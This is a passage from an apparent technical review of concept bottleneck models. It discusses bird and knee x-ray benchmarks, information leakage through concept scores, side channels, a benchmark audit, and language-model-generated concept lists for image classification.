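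The sequential x-ray bottleneck model also needed fewer images, performing about as well with about a quarter of the data as the unrestricted model did with all of it. It still needed more labels, since a quarter of the 21,340 training x-rays with eleven labels each comes to about 59,000 labels, compared with 21,340 grades for the unrestricted model. That tradeoff can be worthwhile in medicine, because each new x-ray requires a patient, while a doctor already looking at an x-ray can record a few more findings. On birds, the joint model did only slightly better than the unrestricted one when data were scarce.

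Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation of the x-ray result from linear regression. They suppose that a model must learn $k$ concepts from inputs with $d$ dimensions, and that the answer depends on the input only through those concepts. For an independently trained bottleneck and a very large training set, they derive

$$\frac{\text{excess error of bottleneck}}{\text{excess error of unrestricted model}} \le \frac{k/d + r}{1 + r}.$$

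Excess error is the error beyond the unavoidable noise, and $r$ is the noise variance of the concepts divided by that of the answer. With 10 concepts and 100 input dimensions, the bottleneck has at most 28% of the unrestricted model's excess error when $r = 1/4$, and at most 82% when $r = 4$. The bound never exceeds 100% because the calculation assumes that the list of concepts is complete and that all relationships are linear. It can therefore help explain a gain in accuracy on x-rays but not a loss on birds.

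In another experiment, the bottleneck also helped on birds. The researchers cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background, using a different kind of background for each species during training. They then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The unrestricted model misidentified 62.7% of the birds, and the bottleneck models 48.2% to 49.6%. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so such an attribute appeared against many backgrounds in training and the network relied less on any one of them. Koh and colleagues describe this as a toy experiment and do not expect every list of concepts to give such protection.

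### Why the two tasks differ

Radiologists use the x-ray findings to assign the grade. The same project recorded both, and two knees with the same grade can have different findings. Koh and colleagues also adjusted the task to suit the concepts. The original scale has five grades, but the Osteoarthritis Initiative recorded most findings only for people who had reached grade 2 in at least one knee. The researchers assumed that everyone else had none of these findings. As a result, the concepts could not separate most knees of grade 0 from those of grade 1, so the researchers merged the two grades. The favourable x-ray result therefore applies to the merged scale, and an unrestricted model might have learned from the pixels to distinguish grade 0 from grade 1.

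Crowdworkers who were not bird experts labelled the bird attributes, one person per photograph. Some described a belly as red where others chose "rufous", a reddish brown. To reduce this noise, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows had black wings, every crow was labelled "black wings", even if the photograph hid its wings. Males and females of a species received the same labels, however different they looked. After the vote, the researchers kept only the attributes that at least ten species had, which left 112 of the original 312.

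After this averaging, each species has its own profile of 112 attributes. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that the attributes therefore describe the answer completely. This means a missing concept cannot explain the loss of accuracy on birds. The independent model got 3.4% of the attributes wrong, or about four per photograph. If errors on different attributes were independent, it would have got all 112 right in 2% of photographs. It still named 76% of the birds correctly, because most profiles differ in several attributes, so the right species is often still the closest match after a few mistakes.

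The averaging may also have made the task much easier for the concept model. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) trained one on the crowdworkers' original labels for individual photographs, using all 312 attributes. It identified 39.6% of birds correctly, choosing among only 25 species. A concept model with machine-generated scores reached 84.8% on the same species, so the photographs contained enough information for much higher accuracy. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the original labels seriously limited accuracy.

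This matters for the wider literature because researchers use the bird data far more often than the knee x-rays. Among 123 papers on concept bottleneck models since 2020, Skirzyński and colleagues counted 72 that used the bird data and 6 that used the x-rays. Saralajew and colleagues, who audited the bird benchmark, raise the separate question of whether accurate models use the attributes as their names suggest.

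### What happens when concepts are missing

Espinosa Zarlenga trained bird models with different numbers of concepts to study the effect of incomplete lists. When concepts were missing, accuracy fell most in models that limit leakage, such as those trained independently. A joint model can adjust its remaining concept scores to carry some of the missing information, but an independent model's final layer learns only from the human labels. If the list omits breast colour, that layer cannot distinguish two species that differ only in breast colour.

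One of his tests kept a random quarter of the attribute groups, such as wing colour or size, which left 22 of the 112 concepts. The independent model then identified 47.6% of birds correctly. A model with the same 22 concepts and a side channel of 500 unnamed units identified 73.3%. Both predicted the listed concepts about equally well, so poor concept detection cannot explain the 26-point gap. The second model's higher accuracy shows how much useful information from the photographs the 22 concepts left out. Choosing the 22 concepts carefully instead of at random would probably reduce the loss.

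With real data, it is hard to determine which concepts are missing, because nobody knows the true rule that links concepts to the answer. Skirzyński and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing a rule. They generated small pictures of cartoon robots and had models classify each as a "Glorp" or a "Drent". A robot scores six points for each of five features, such as a round head or antennae, and eight for pointy feet. It loses three points for knees and two for elbows. Robots with more than 16.5 points are usually Glorps, with a little randomness near the threshold. A model with access to every feature would be right 99% of the time.

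An unrestricted network reached 88% accuracy, while a concept bottleneck model with seven of the eight relevant features reached 84.5%. The missing feature, elbows, accounted for part of the gap, but poor detection also contributed. At a resolution of 32 by 32 pixels, the network's predictions about knees were no better than chance, but its final layer had been trained on the true labels and so relied on knees. Accuracy rose when the researchers forced the final layer to ignore them. Koh and colleagues similarly dropped eight rare x-ray findings because including them made the grades less accurate. Removing a concept can thus improve a model if the network can't detect it reliably.

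The second list imitated what an annotator might write after seeing only some of the robots. The training pictures contained six of the ten foot shapes, so the list named those six shapes instead of the general distinction between pointy and flat feet. In the test, 40% of the robots had an unlisted foot shape, so all six foot concepts were false for them. Accuracy fell to 77.6%, which is 10.4 points below the unrestricted network that had trained on the same six shapes. The second list was less complete than the better one, although it had twelve concepts instead of seven.

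The researchers then gave the models the true concept values to see whether better detection would solve the problem. With the first list, accuracy rose to 92%, above the unrestricted network. With the second, it reached only 85.7%, and most of the remaining errors were on robots with unlisted feet, which confirms that the second model's main problem was its list.

Giving a model additional information from the image recovered much of the lost accuracy. A concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector of 16 numbers instead of a single score, reached 85.8% with the incomplete list. The extra numbers can carry information beyond the named concepts, so this model also has a side channel.

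An incomplete list of concepts can also lower accuracy in a model without a bottleneck. One of the designs that Skirzyński and colleagues tested uses the same general encoding of the image to predict the answer and to detect concepts. When they retrained it without the concept labels, it became about 8 points more accurate. In the 2020 bird experiment, by contrast, concept labels improved a network that did not have to base its answers on concepts. Whether concept labels help seems to depend on how well they fit the task.

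### When the rule is known

Concepts gave a much larger advantage in a second invented task, checking completed Sudoku boards. A board is valid if each of its nine rows, nine columns and nine blocks contains every digit from 1 to 9 exactly once, so 27 yes-or-no concepts fully determine the answer. Skirzyński and colleagues let each model decline to answer when it was unsure, and set a target of 99% accuracy on the boards it answered. The concept bottleneck model answered 79.8% of boards, and the unrestricted network answered 2.6%.

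The comparison overstates the benefit of the readable step, because the two networks had different structures. The concept model received its information already grouped by row, column and block, while the unrestricted network had to learn those groupings from only 600 training boards. An unrestricted network with the same groupings might have done much better.

Even here, small detection errors added up. The model judged 97.5% of the individual constraints correctly but made at least one mistake on a quarter of the boards. With blurrier images, it judged 92.3% correctly and made at least one mistake on 59% of boards. If the errors had been independent, they would have affected 50% and 89% of boards. They cluster on fewer boards because one misread digit can cause mistakes on a row, a column and a block at once.

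Building the rule into a model also protects it from bad training labels. In another version of the task, the researchers gave the models the digits directly and reversed 30% of the valid-or-invalid labels. The unrestricted network lost about 20 points of accuracy, and a concept model that learned its final step from the labels lost about five. A concept model that used the Sudoku rule as its final step lost no accuracy, because it did not learn that step from the labels.

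## Do the concepts explain the accuracy?

The joint bird model of Koh and colleagues sends 112 attribute scores to its final layer and classifies about 80% of birds correctly. Some of that accuracy may come from information that a person reading the attributes never sees, because each score is a real number whose exact value can carry more than the attribute's name describes. The accuracy therefore doesn't show that the named attributes are enough to identify 80% of the birds.

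### How a score can carry the answer

In the four-animal example, if stripes are the only concept on the list, a final predictor that receives hard scores has to guess between two animals and is right half the time. Suppose the network instead gives soft scores of 0.97 to zebras, 0.91 to tigers, 0.09 to lions and 0.03 to horses. A reader would correctly take both 0.97 and 0.91 to mean "probably striped". But a final predictor that has learned which score goes with which animal can name all four. Accuracy on the answer rises from 50% to 100%, while accuracy on the concept stays at 100%.

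Compared with giving 0.97 to every striped animal and 0.03 to every other animal, this arrangement raises the average log-loss on the concept by only 0.03 nats, but it can lower the log-loss on the answer by almost 0.69 nats. Joint training will therefore favour it unless the designer weights concept errors about twenty times as heavily as answer errors. For birds, Koh and colleagues gave concept errors one hundredth of the weight of answer errors.

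A model can reach high accuracy even when its concepts are uninformative. All four animals have four legs, so a correct "yes" for "has four legs" doesn't help to tell them apart. But if the model gives each animal a different score, such as 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, every score still counts as a correct "yes" and also identifies the animal.

Sequential training removes the reward for leaking, but a network can still leak. If stripes are easier to see on zebras than on tigers, a network trained only to detect stripes will be more confident about zebras, and the final layer can use that difference to tell the two apart. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, credit Anita Mahinpei and colleagues with showing in 2021 that sequentially trained models leak about as much as jointly trained ones. According to Espinosa Zarlenga, the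 2021 work also showed that soft scores let the final predictor use information about other concepts and the answer.

Leakage can make a correction harmful. If a person confirms that a tiger is striped and changes the score for "striped" from 0.91 to 1, the final layer will classify the animal as a zebra.

Also in 2021, Andrei Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps to estimate how much each pixel in a picture affects a score. Saralajew and colleagues describe examples in which the maps for wing pattern and leg colour covered the whole bird. The examples were selected and saliency maps are approximate, but the examples suggest that a network can predict an attribute accurately without using the relevant part of the bird.

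One remedy is to round every score to yes or no before it reaches the final layer. In the stripes example, this returns accuracy to 50%. Marton Havasi and colleagues proposed these hard scores for this purpose in 2022. They also had the network predict concepts one after another, so that each prediction could depend on the earlier ones, and added a side channel for information missing from the concept list. According to Espinosa Zarlenga, their model is among those that respond to corrections at least about as well as models with very little leakage.

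Rounding each concept to yes or no removes only the extra information in its exact value. A network could still recognise the species first and then output that species' usual attributes.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by comparing a predicted score with the true concept. For concept $i$, with true value $C_i$ and predicted score $\hat{C}_i$, they define

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{C}_i;Y) - I(C_i;Y)}{H(Y)}\right).$$

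CTL stands for concepts-task leakage. In the example with four animals, the answer has an entropy of $\ln 4$. The true label for stripes provides half of that information, $\ln 2$, and the leaky score provides all of it, so the leakage is 0.5. A companion measure, interconcept leakage, applies the same comparison to the information that the scores carry about one another.

Models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on computer-generated pictures of simple solid shapes, giving concept errors a weight of 0.1 in one model and 0.01 in the other. Both models had concept and answer accuracies of 1.000. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true values, the first model did as well as a final predictor trained on true concepts from the start. The second did 67 percentage points worse because its final layer had learned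 to use something other than the concepts.

Across eight test settings, higher leakage was associated with a larger loss of this kind. The correlation ranged from 0.49 on photographs of skin lesions to 0.84 on the solid shapes, and was 0.72 on birds.

The experiments also identified several causes of leakage. Models leaked more when training put little weight on the concepts, and when scores could be any real number instead of a probability. Removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using a linear final layer for a task that needed a more complicated rule increased it in seven of nine. In the linear-layer comparisons, the list held all the necessary information, but the final layer couldn't combine it as the task required, so the network did some of the combining earlier and passed the result through the scores.

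A low CTL is weaker evidence than a high one. A score that detects stripes badly but also encodes the species may carry about as much total information as the true concept, which would put CTL near zero. CTL also examines one concept at a time, so it could miss information about the species that appears only when many scores are combined.

### Concept embedding models

In 2022, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced *concept embedding models*, which give each concept a vector instead of a single score. For each concept, the network computes two vectors from the image, $v^+$ for the case where the concept is present and $v^-$ for the case where it is absent. From these it computes a probability $p$ that the concept is present, and then mixes the two:

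$$v = p\,v^+ + (1-p)\,v^-.$$

The final predictor receives the mixed vectors for all 112 concepts. At 16 numbers per vector, that is 1,792 numbers, while a person sees 112 probabilities. Training penalises the network if $p$ is wrong, but does not limit what else the vectors contain. A person can correct a concept by setting $p$ to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. Because the network computed both vectors from the image, the selected one can still carry other information about the bird.

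The embedding model's inventors presented it as a way to avoid the trade-off between accuracy and explainability. It is often more accurate than an ordinary concept model. When Saralajew and colleagues trained both to identify birds, using the same kind of base network, the embedding model named the correct species 76.9% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the ordinary joint model.

There is good evidence that the named concepts don't explain this accuracy. Parisini and colleagues point out that in the 2022 paper, cutting the number of bird concepts by up to 90%, from 112 to about eleven, left accuracy essentially unchanged. In their own tests, embedding models gave more accurate answers when their vectors carried more information about the answer, but concept accuracy had no clear relation to answer accuracy.

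Stronger supervision doesn't solve the problem. In an ordinary concept model, putting more weight on the concepts reduces leakage, at least up to a point. In embedding models, it also increased the information that each concept's vector carried about the *other* concepts. Parisini and colleagues conclude that these models favour accuracy over interpretability and may be unsuitable for high-risk uses. Mutual information is hard to estimate in many dimensions, so their estimates are less reliable for vectors than for single scores. They therefore compare embedding models only with one another and don't subtract the information in the true concepts.

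### How much a model uses its side channel

Concept embedding models carry their side channel inside the concept vectors. Other designs keep it separate, for example as a few hundred extra unnamed units. In either case, a designer needs to know how much the model's answers depend on the side channel.

Havasi and colleagues proposed a completeness score, which divides the information the concepts provide about the answer by the information the concepts and the input together provide about it. Debot and Marra object that this measures what the concepts could explain, even if the model doesn't use them. For example, the score is 1 when the concepts determine the answer but the final layer copies it from a side-channel unit.

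They propose a *sidechannel independence score*, the share of predictions that stay the same after someone switches off the side channel. To switch it off, they replace its output with a value that doesn't depend on the image, such as the average over the training set. A score of 60% means that four in ten predictions change. With 1,000 test images, the standard bound they cite puts the true score within about 4.3 points of the measured one, at 95% confidence. (They give 2 points, which would take about 4,600 images.)

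Debot and Marra tested five designs on two tasks. In the first, models judged whether celebrities in photographs were male, young or attractive, and the concepts were other facial attributes, which aren't enough to determine the answer. In the second, models added two handwritten digits, and the concepts were the digits, which determine the sum. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels, even in designs that could have computed the sum from the digits.

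The researchers then added a training penalty for every difference between the predictions with and without the side channel. Designs with a flexible final predictor learned to add the digits accurately without using the side channel. On the faces, relying less on the side channel reduced accuracy, although the loss could be small. For a linear model that judged whether a person was young, the most accurate version without the penalty was right 84.94% of the time, and the most accurate with it 84.75%. The largest weights in the penalised model were on named attributes such as grey hair, whereas many of the largest in the unpenalised model were on unnamed units.

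Linear final predictors were accurate on the sums only when they depended entirely on the side channel. Replacing one design's learned rules with rules from a decision tree gave it nearly perfect accuracy and nearly perfect independence from the side channel. The apparent loss of accuracy from using only the digits had come from an overly simple final step.

The independence score can also mislead, because an average of many side-channel vectors may be unlike anything the final predictor saw in training, and that alone could change some predictions. The penalised models learned their own replacement value, so this problem probably affected them less, which would exaggerate their advantage. The score also doesn't measure leakage inside the concept scores. Debot and Marra used hard scores to limit that leakage.

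### The audit of the bird benchmark

In 2026, Saralajew and colleagues published an audit of where bird models get their accuracy. They began with the attribute labels. Koh and colleagues had used a majority vote to assign the same labels to every bird of a species. These labels agree with the annotators' judgements of individual photographs on about 82% of image–attribute pairs. Agreement is still only 84% among judgements the annotators marked as definite, so hesitant guesses explain little of the mismatch.

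This makes very high concept accuracy suspicious. A network that reported what the annotator of each photograph saw would match the species labels about 82% of the time, yet the models in the audit matched them about 95% of the time. To reach 95%, a network has to report attributes that are typical of the species but hidden in the photograph. A careful observer might match the labels more than 82% of the time, though, because the annotators also made mistakes.

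The researchers next trained three kinds of classifier to predict a bird's species from the per-image annotations alone, without the photograph. The best was right 37.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing among 200 species and more than 70% for widely used concept models. Saralajew and colleagues treat 37.5% as the middle of a rough range, because each photograph had only one annotator and yes-or-no answers can't express degrees. A network trained on thousands of noisy labels can average out individual mistakes, so it might legitimately detect attributes better than a single crowdworker.

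### Where the extra accuracy comes from

To find the source of the extra accuracy, the researchers trained simple linear classifiers to predict the species from a model's concept scores alone. They did this for models trained on each kind of label and compared the classifiers' accuracy with the models' own.

| Model and training labels | Own accuracy | From soft scores | From rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|
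| Concept embedding, per-image labels | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |
| Joint concept model, per-image labels | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Concept embedding, species labels | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Joint concept model, species labels | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |

With per-image labels, classifiers that received only the embedding model's scores fell about 15 points short of its accuracy. A linear classifier that received the hidden vectors recovered all of it, which suggests that the vectors contained the missing information and that the classifiers weren't too weak to find it. Rounding the scores removed another 13 points. The remaining accuracy, 38.8%, is close to what the annotations support.

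Rounding made almost no difference to models trained on species labels. Each species has its own profile of attributes, so when a network recognises the species and reports that profile, the pattern of yes and no values identifies the species. Parisini and colleagues treat hard, independently trained models as free of leakage by construction, and their leakage measure is near zero for these models. But the measure uses the species labels as the true concepts, so it would not detect this problem.

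Saralajew and colleagues then used a network that computes each concept score from a single small patch of a 224-by-224-pixel image, so that a score for "curved beak" couldn't combine evidence from the head, wings and background. They trained the networks only to predict concepts, except in the last row below. A linear classifier then predicted the species from the scores.

| What each concept score can use | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
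|---|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | Concepts only | 95.8% | 72% |
| A patch of 33 × 33 pixels | Concepts only | 90.4% | 43% |
| A patch of 17 × 17 pixels | Concepts only | 84.0% | 32% |
| A patch of 9 × 9 pixels | Concepts only | 76.2% | 16% |
| A patch of 33 × 33 pixels | Concepts and species | 70.6% | 55% |

In the last row, adding the species to the training objective raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. The concept scores became more useful for identifying the species even though they were less accurate about the attributes they name.

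The fall from 72% to 43% is harder to interpret because small patches remove legitimate evidence about shape, pattern and size as well as unrelated clues. The average number of wrong attributes per photograph rose from about five to about eleven, which would lower species accuracy even without leakage. The 43% is close to the 37.5% from the annotations, but the same design reached only 25% when trained on per-image labels, so the similarity shouldn't be given much weight.

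Saralajew and colleagues state further limits. They did not test every combination of their design choices, and switching to a small-patch network may change more than the patch size. Their small-patch models also used photographs cropped around the bird, while the standard models in the audit did not. They studied only this data set, and they present the experiments as evidence about how species information gets into the scores, not as an exact breakdown.

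Another source of species information may be the overall size of the scores. A standard concept model computes each score by multiplying an image vector by a concept vector, so a longer image vector makes all the scores larger in magnitude. When the researchers fixed the lengths of both vectors, concept accuracy hardly changed (82.8% to 81.6%), but species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%. The lengths may have carried species information, but fixing them also squeezed every score into a narrow range, which could have made the final layer harder to train.

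Small patches show exactly where each score comes from. With species labels, the highest score for a head or bill attribute lay near the correct part 80% of the time, compared with 21% for wings, 18% for the body and 1% for the tail. The network often used the head to predict the colour of the belly. This works because the head is a good clue to the species, and the species label determines the belly colour. With per-image labels, the figure rose to 46% for the body and fell to 59% for the head.

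The researchers also blurred the part each attribute refers to. In the concept embedding model, this lowered the attribute's score by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but changed the predicted species in 19.4% of tests. A person looking at the scores would have seen almost no reason for the new prediction.

### Can leakage be benign?

Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsies, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts. If the model encodes evidence of spread in the score for tumour grade, a doctor can't check that evidence, and correcting the grade may change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade. Parisini and colleagues advise adding the missing concepts or, if that is impossible, concluding that the task doesn't suit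 a concept model.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that this advice would rule out most real applications, since real lists are nearly always incomplete. He would let the model use the missing information but keep it apart from the named concepts. He calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. The additional part of the representation, $R$, must supply what the concepts lack, so that

$$I(Y;R\mid C) \approx I(Y;X\mid C).$$

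The model must also store its information about each named concept in the part that a correction changes. In the cancer example, a doctor could then correct the tumour grade without altering the evidence of spread.

To encourage this, he adds a training penalty for wrong answers when the model receives the true values of all the concepts. The penalty favors a final layer that uses those values and unnamed units that supply what the concepts leave out. He mainly tested the bird model with 22 concepts and 500 unnamed units, which was about 26 points more accurate than the independent model with the same concepts. Correcting this model's concepts barely improved its accuracy without the penalty, but helped when the penalty was used. After several corrections, the model trained with the penalty was more accurate than the independent model with every concept corrected. He found similar trends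 on four other data sets or versions of data sets. This is good evidence that leakage doesn't necessarily make corrections useless.

His evidence that the model remains equally interpretable is weaker. For each species, he listed the five concepts with the largest weights in the final layer and compared the lists for the two models. On average, the lists shared 4.31 concepts, almost as many as the 4.45 shared by two models trained from different random starting points. Without the penalty, the overlap was 2.01.

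But the 500 unnamed units can matter a great deal without appearing in a list of five. Many small weights can add up to a large effect, and a weight's effect depends on how much its input varies. On at least a quarter of the birds, the model was right and the independent model was wrong, although both detected the concepts about equally well, so much of that gain must depend on the unnamed units. A more direct test would be to switch those units off and count how many answers change, as Debot and Marra do.

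Espinosa Zarlenga calls the full list of 112 bird attributes complete because every species has its own profile in the species labels. In their audit, Saralajew and colleagues call it incomplete in a different sense, because the attributes that annotators recorded for a single photograph usually don't identify the species. This second sense matters more to someone checking an individual prediction. Saralajew and colleagues also found species information inside the scores for named attributes, where correcting a score would disturb it. This leakage doesn't meet Espinosa Zarlenga's definition of benign. They agree with him that some leakage can be acceptable, but ask researchers to identify it before crediting the concepts with the accuracy.

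Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that a person reading a leaky model's concepts can't fully reconstruct its reasoning. He argues that any model with an incomplete list of concepts has this limitation, and that a partial explanation from an accurate model is better than one from an inaccurate model. But when a strict bottleneck with hard scores recommends chemotherapy, the doctor knows that the recommendation depends only on the listed findings, and can see that they include nothing about the spread of the cancer. If a model with a side channel makes the same recommendation, the doctor can check and correct the tumour grade, but can't tell whether the model found evidence of spread or whether that evidence was sound. The second model may well recommend the right treatment for more patients, but its additional accuracy comes from information the doctor can't inspect, so it doesn't show that a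 readable bottleneck could have achieved the same result.

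## Do machine-written concepts close the gap on larger tasks?

Crowdworkers made about 3.7 million judgements to label 312 attributes in every photograph of the bird data set. ImageNet, a standard test for image classifiers, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, so labelling it in the same detail would take about 400 million judgements. Around 2022, researchers began giving this work to other AI models.

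### From class names to concept scores

In the usual pipeline, a language model receives the names of the classes and writes a list of features that might identify them, such as "a red comb" for a hen. An image-text model such as CLIP then turns the photograph $x$ and each phrase $t_j$ into vectors, $E_I(x)$ and $E_T(t_j)$. The concept score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$c_j = \frac{E_I(x)\cdot E_T(t_j)}{\lVert E_I(x)\rVert\,\lVert E_T(t_j)\rVert}.$$

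Finally, a linear layer learns how much each score should count for or against each class. People still have to label each training photograph with its class, but not with its concepts.

Three designs from 2022 and 2023 established this approach. Post-hoc concept bottleneck models, by Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues, keep a trained network fixed and find a direction in its internal vectors for each concept, using either example images or text. LaBo, short for "language in a bottle", by Yue Yang and colleagues, feeds CLIP's scores for machine-written phrases directly into the final layer. Label-free concept bottleneck models, by Tuomas Oikarinen and colleagues, train a layer on top of any image network to reproduce CLIP's scores, so the finished model doesn't need CLIP.

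*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) lists the published ImageNet accuracies as 83.97% for LaBo and 71.95% for the label-free model. The label-free model is built on ResNet-50, which reaches 76.15% when unrestricted, according to *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026), so the label-free model lost about four points. LaBo used a different image network, so its higher figure doesn't mean that it lost less accuracy. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) lists LaBo at 72.1% on ImageNet in a group of models with older image networks. It lists no ImageNet result for the post-hoc model, but on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, that model reached 52.0%, against 68.8% for the label-free model. The post-hoc model's designers also offered a version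 with a side channel to recover accuracy.

### Why random words can work

In 2023, An Yan and colleagues replaced a model's machine-written concepts with random words and found that it could be about as accurate as before. In a similar test by Tapli and colleagues on 100 ImageNet classes, linear models exceeded 85% accuracy with strings such as "hboxpfschan", and also with terms from Roman law.

For example, suppose an image network summarises each photograph in two numbers, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the scores for two meaningless words are $s_1 = a_1 + a_2$ and $s_2 = a_1 - a_2$. Then $a_1 = (s_1+s_2)/2$ and $a_2 = (s_1-s_2)/2$. The weights of a linear final layer applied to the scores can include this arithmetic, so the layer can compute anything an unrestricted linear classifier could compute from $a_1$ and $a_2$.

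Tapli and colleagues call this the "linearity problem". If one matrix $W_c$ turns the network's features $f(x)$ into concept scores and another, $W_f$, turns the scores into an answer, the two collapse into one:

$$W_f W_c f(x) = W f(x).$$

The conclusion that the model's behaviour doesn't depend on the list of concepts is true only if the list is long enough. With 10 concepts and 2,048 features, the final layer $W$ can use only 10 combinations of the features, and the concepts determine which ones. With 2,048 concepts whose scores are independent, $W$ can reproduce any linear classifier of those features.

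Fewer scores may be enough in practice. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, consider a network whose feature vectors have $d$ numbers but vary in only $m$ independent directions. Each vector is $a = Uz$, where the columns of $U$ are those directions and $z$ has $m$ numbers. If a random matrix $P$ produces at least $m$ scores, $c = \sigma(Pa)$, then

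$$a = U(PU)^{\dagger}\sigma^{-1}(c).$$

Here $\sigma$ is any reversible function applied to each score, and $\dagger$ marks the pseudoinverse, which solves the resulting linear equations. The formula undoes $\sigma$, finds $z$ and rebuilds the features exactly. If a network's 2,048-number feature vectors varied in only 300 directions, 300 random scores would normally be enough. Real features meet this condition only approximately, but the result explains how a list of scores much shorter than the feature vector can still preserve nearly all of its information.

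Tapli and colleagues propose adding a non-linear step to the part of the network that predicts concepts, so that the two matrices can no longer be combined into one. With this change, switching from relevant concepts to random words lowered accuracy on the 100 ImageNet classes by about 25 percentage points. Accuracy with random words was still around 60%, compared with 1% for guessing. The non-linear step therefore makes the choice of concepts matter more, but the scores for random words still carry a lot of information about the class.

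The change also lowers accuracy when the concepts are relevant, and the researchers use distillation to recover some of it. They first train an unrestricted linear classifier on the image network's features. They then train the concept model's final layer to match that classifier's probabilities as well as the correct labels. The probabilities can show, for example, that one photograph of a wolf looks rather like a husky. On the 100 ImageNet classes, distillation raised accuracy from 82.27% to 85.47%, compared with 91.30% for the unrestricted classifier. On Places365, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, it raised accuracy from 33.64% to 35.44%, compared with 47.33% for the unrestricted classifier.

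Distillation changes only the final layer, so these gains come from better use of the same scores. That layer may be making better use of the named concepts or of leakage, and Tapli and colleagues say that distilled models need further tests for leakage. The cause of their smallest gaps is also uncertain. With the same ResNet-50 image network, replacing SAIL with SigLIP as the image-text model that supplied the target scores raised the concept model's accuracy from 85.56% to 90.12%, only 1.2 points below the unrestricted classifier. SigLIP may recognise the concepts better, or its scores may carry more information unrelated to them. Repeating the random-word test with SigLIP would help to distinguish these explanations.

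### Limiting the number of concepts

A final layer that can use only a few scores for each class has less opportunity to reconstruct the original features. In 2024, Divyansh Srivastava, Ge Yan and Tsui-Wei Weng proposed comparing models at the same *number of effective concepts*, or NEC. This is the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight for each class:

$$\text{NEC} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{r=1}^{C}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\{W_{k,r}\neq 0\},$$

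where $C$ is the number of classes, $K$ the number of concepts and $W_{k,r}$ the weight of concept $k$ for class $r$. They showed that an untrained, random concept layer could match an unrestricted model when it had about as many scores as the network had features. The effect weakened as they reduced the number of scores each class could use. A low limit also keeps explanations short enough to read.

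The paper that introduced the measure also introduced VLG-CBM, a concept model that learns from an object detector's labels. The detector, Grounding DINO, draws a box around anything in an image that matches a written phrase. To save computation, VLG-CBM searches for each concept only in images of the classes the language model assigned it to.

De Santis and colleagues found that this shortcut works even when the number of concepts is limited. Given phrases such as "bird pizza", VLG-CBM came close to the unrestricted model's accuracy on the 200 bird species with only one or two concepts per prediction. If "bird pizza" can be labeled as present only in photographs of one species, a network that learns to detect it has learned to detect that species. When the researchers searched every image for every phrase, accuracy fell substantially for both random and real concepts. Limiting the number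 of concepts therefore can't reveal leakage that was already in the concept labels.

Cagliyan and colleagues later tested concept quality by keeping the VLG-CBM procedure and replacing its concept list with phrases taken from image captions. At five concepts per class, accuracy on birds rose from 75.79% to 76.25%, and two other data sets showed similar gains. Because random words also score highly under the original procedure, a difference of half a point is weak evidence about which list describes the birds better.

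De Santis and colleagues also changed the measure. With three classes, an NEC of five allows at most 15 concepts in the whole model, but different images of one class, such as ImageNet's pineapples in a field and peeled pineapples, may call for different concepts. To calculate their *number of contributing concepts*, they multiply each concept's score by its weight and count how many of the largest products, ignoring sign, make up 95% of the total. An average of five across images and classes means that about five concepts account for nearly all of the evidence for or against a class.

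### Taking concepts from the unrestricted model

A language model that knows only the class names may suggest features that cannot appear in a photograph. De Santis and colleagues found that machine-written concepts for photographs of skin lesions included "warm to the touch" and "medical report". Their own method instead starts from features that an unrestricted network has already learned to use.

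One method trains a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each of the unrestricted model's feature vectors as a combination of a few entries from a learned dictionary. For each entry, GPT-4.1 receives ten images that activate it strongly and ten that don't, and writes a short description without using a class name. GPT-4.1 then labels up to 1,000 images according to whether the description applies. The method uses these labels to train a new concept layer, and a linear layer predicts the class from the concept scores. For ImageNet, the method used 2,648 concepts, which cost roughly $420 to name and label.

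The researchers train on GPT-4.1's marks, which ties each concept's score to its description, at least as GPT-4.1 applies it. They don't use the dictionary entries directly as concepts because each entry's name is only a guess about what it detects.

On ImageNet, this model reached 72.18% accuracy when limited to five contributing concepts per prediction. A label-free model on the same ResNet-50 reached 62.20% under the same limit, and the unrestricted network reached 76.15%. The limit therefore widens the label-free model's gap with the unrestricted network from the published figure of about four points to 14, while the new model's gap is four. Because the limit applies only to the concept models, both gaps include the effects of using fewer scores and of requiring names. Limiting the unrestricted network to five unnamed features per prediction would separate the two effects.

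On birds, meaningful concepts clearly outperformed random words with three to five contributing concepts, but the advantage largely disappeared at ten or more. Even at the lower limits, models with random words did far better than guessing. Some of the accuracy at five concepts may therefore still come from leakage, so relying on the named concepts alone could reduce accuracy by more than four points.

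### Captions instead of a list

Cagliyan and colleagues remove the fixed list. A multimodal model, Qwen3-VL, writes several captions for each image, and a program removes the names of classes and broader groups, so "a cardinal perched on a branch" might become "the object perched on a branch". A separate text classifier, trained only on these captions, predicts the class from each caption and averages the results. It never receives pixels or image vectors, so all the information it uses about an image is in the captions.

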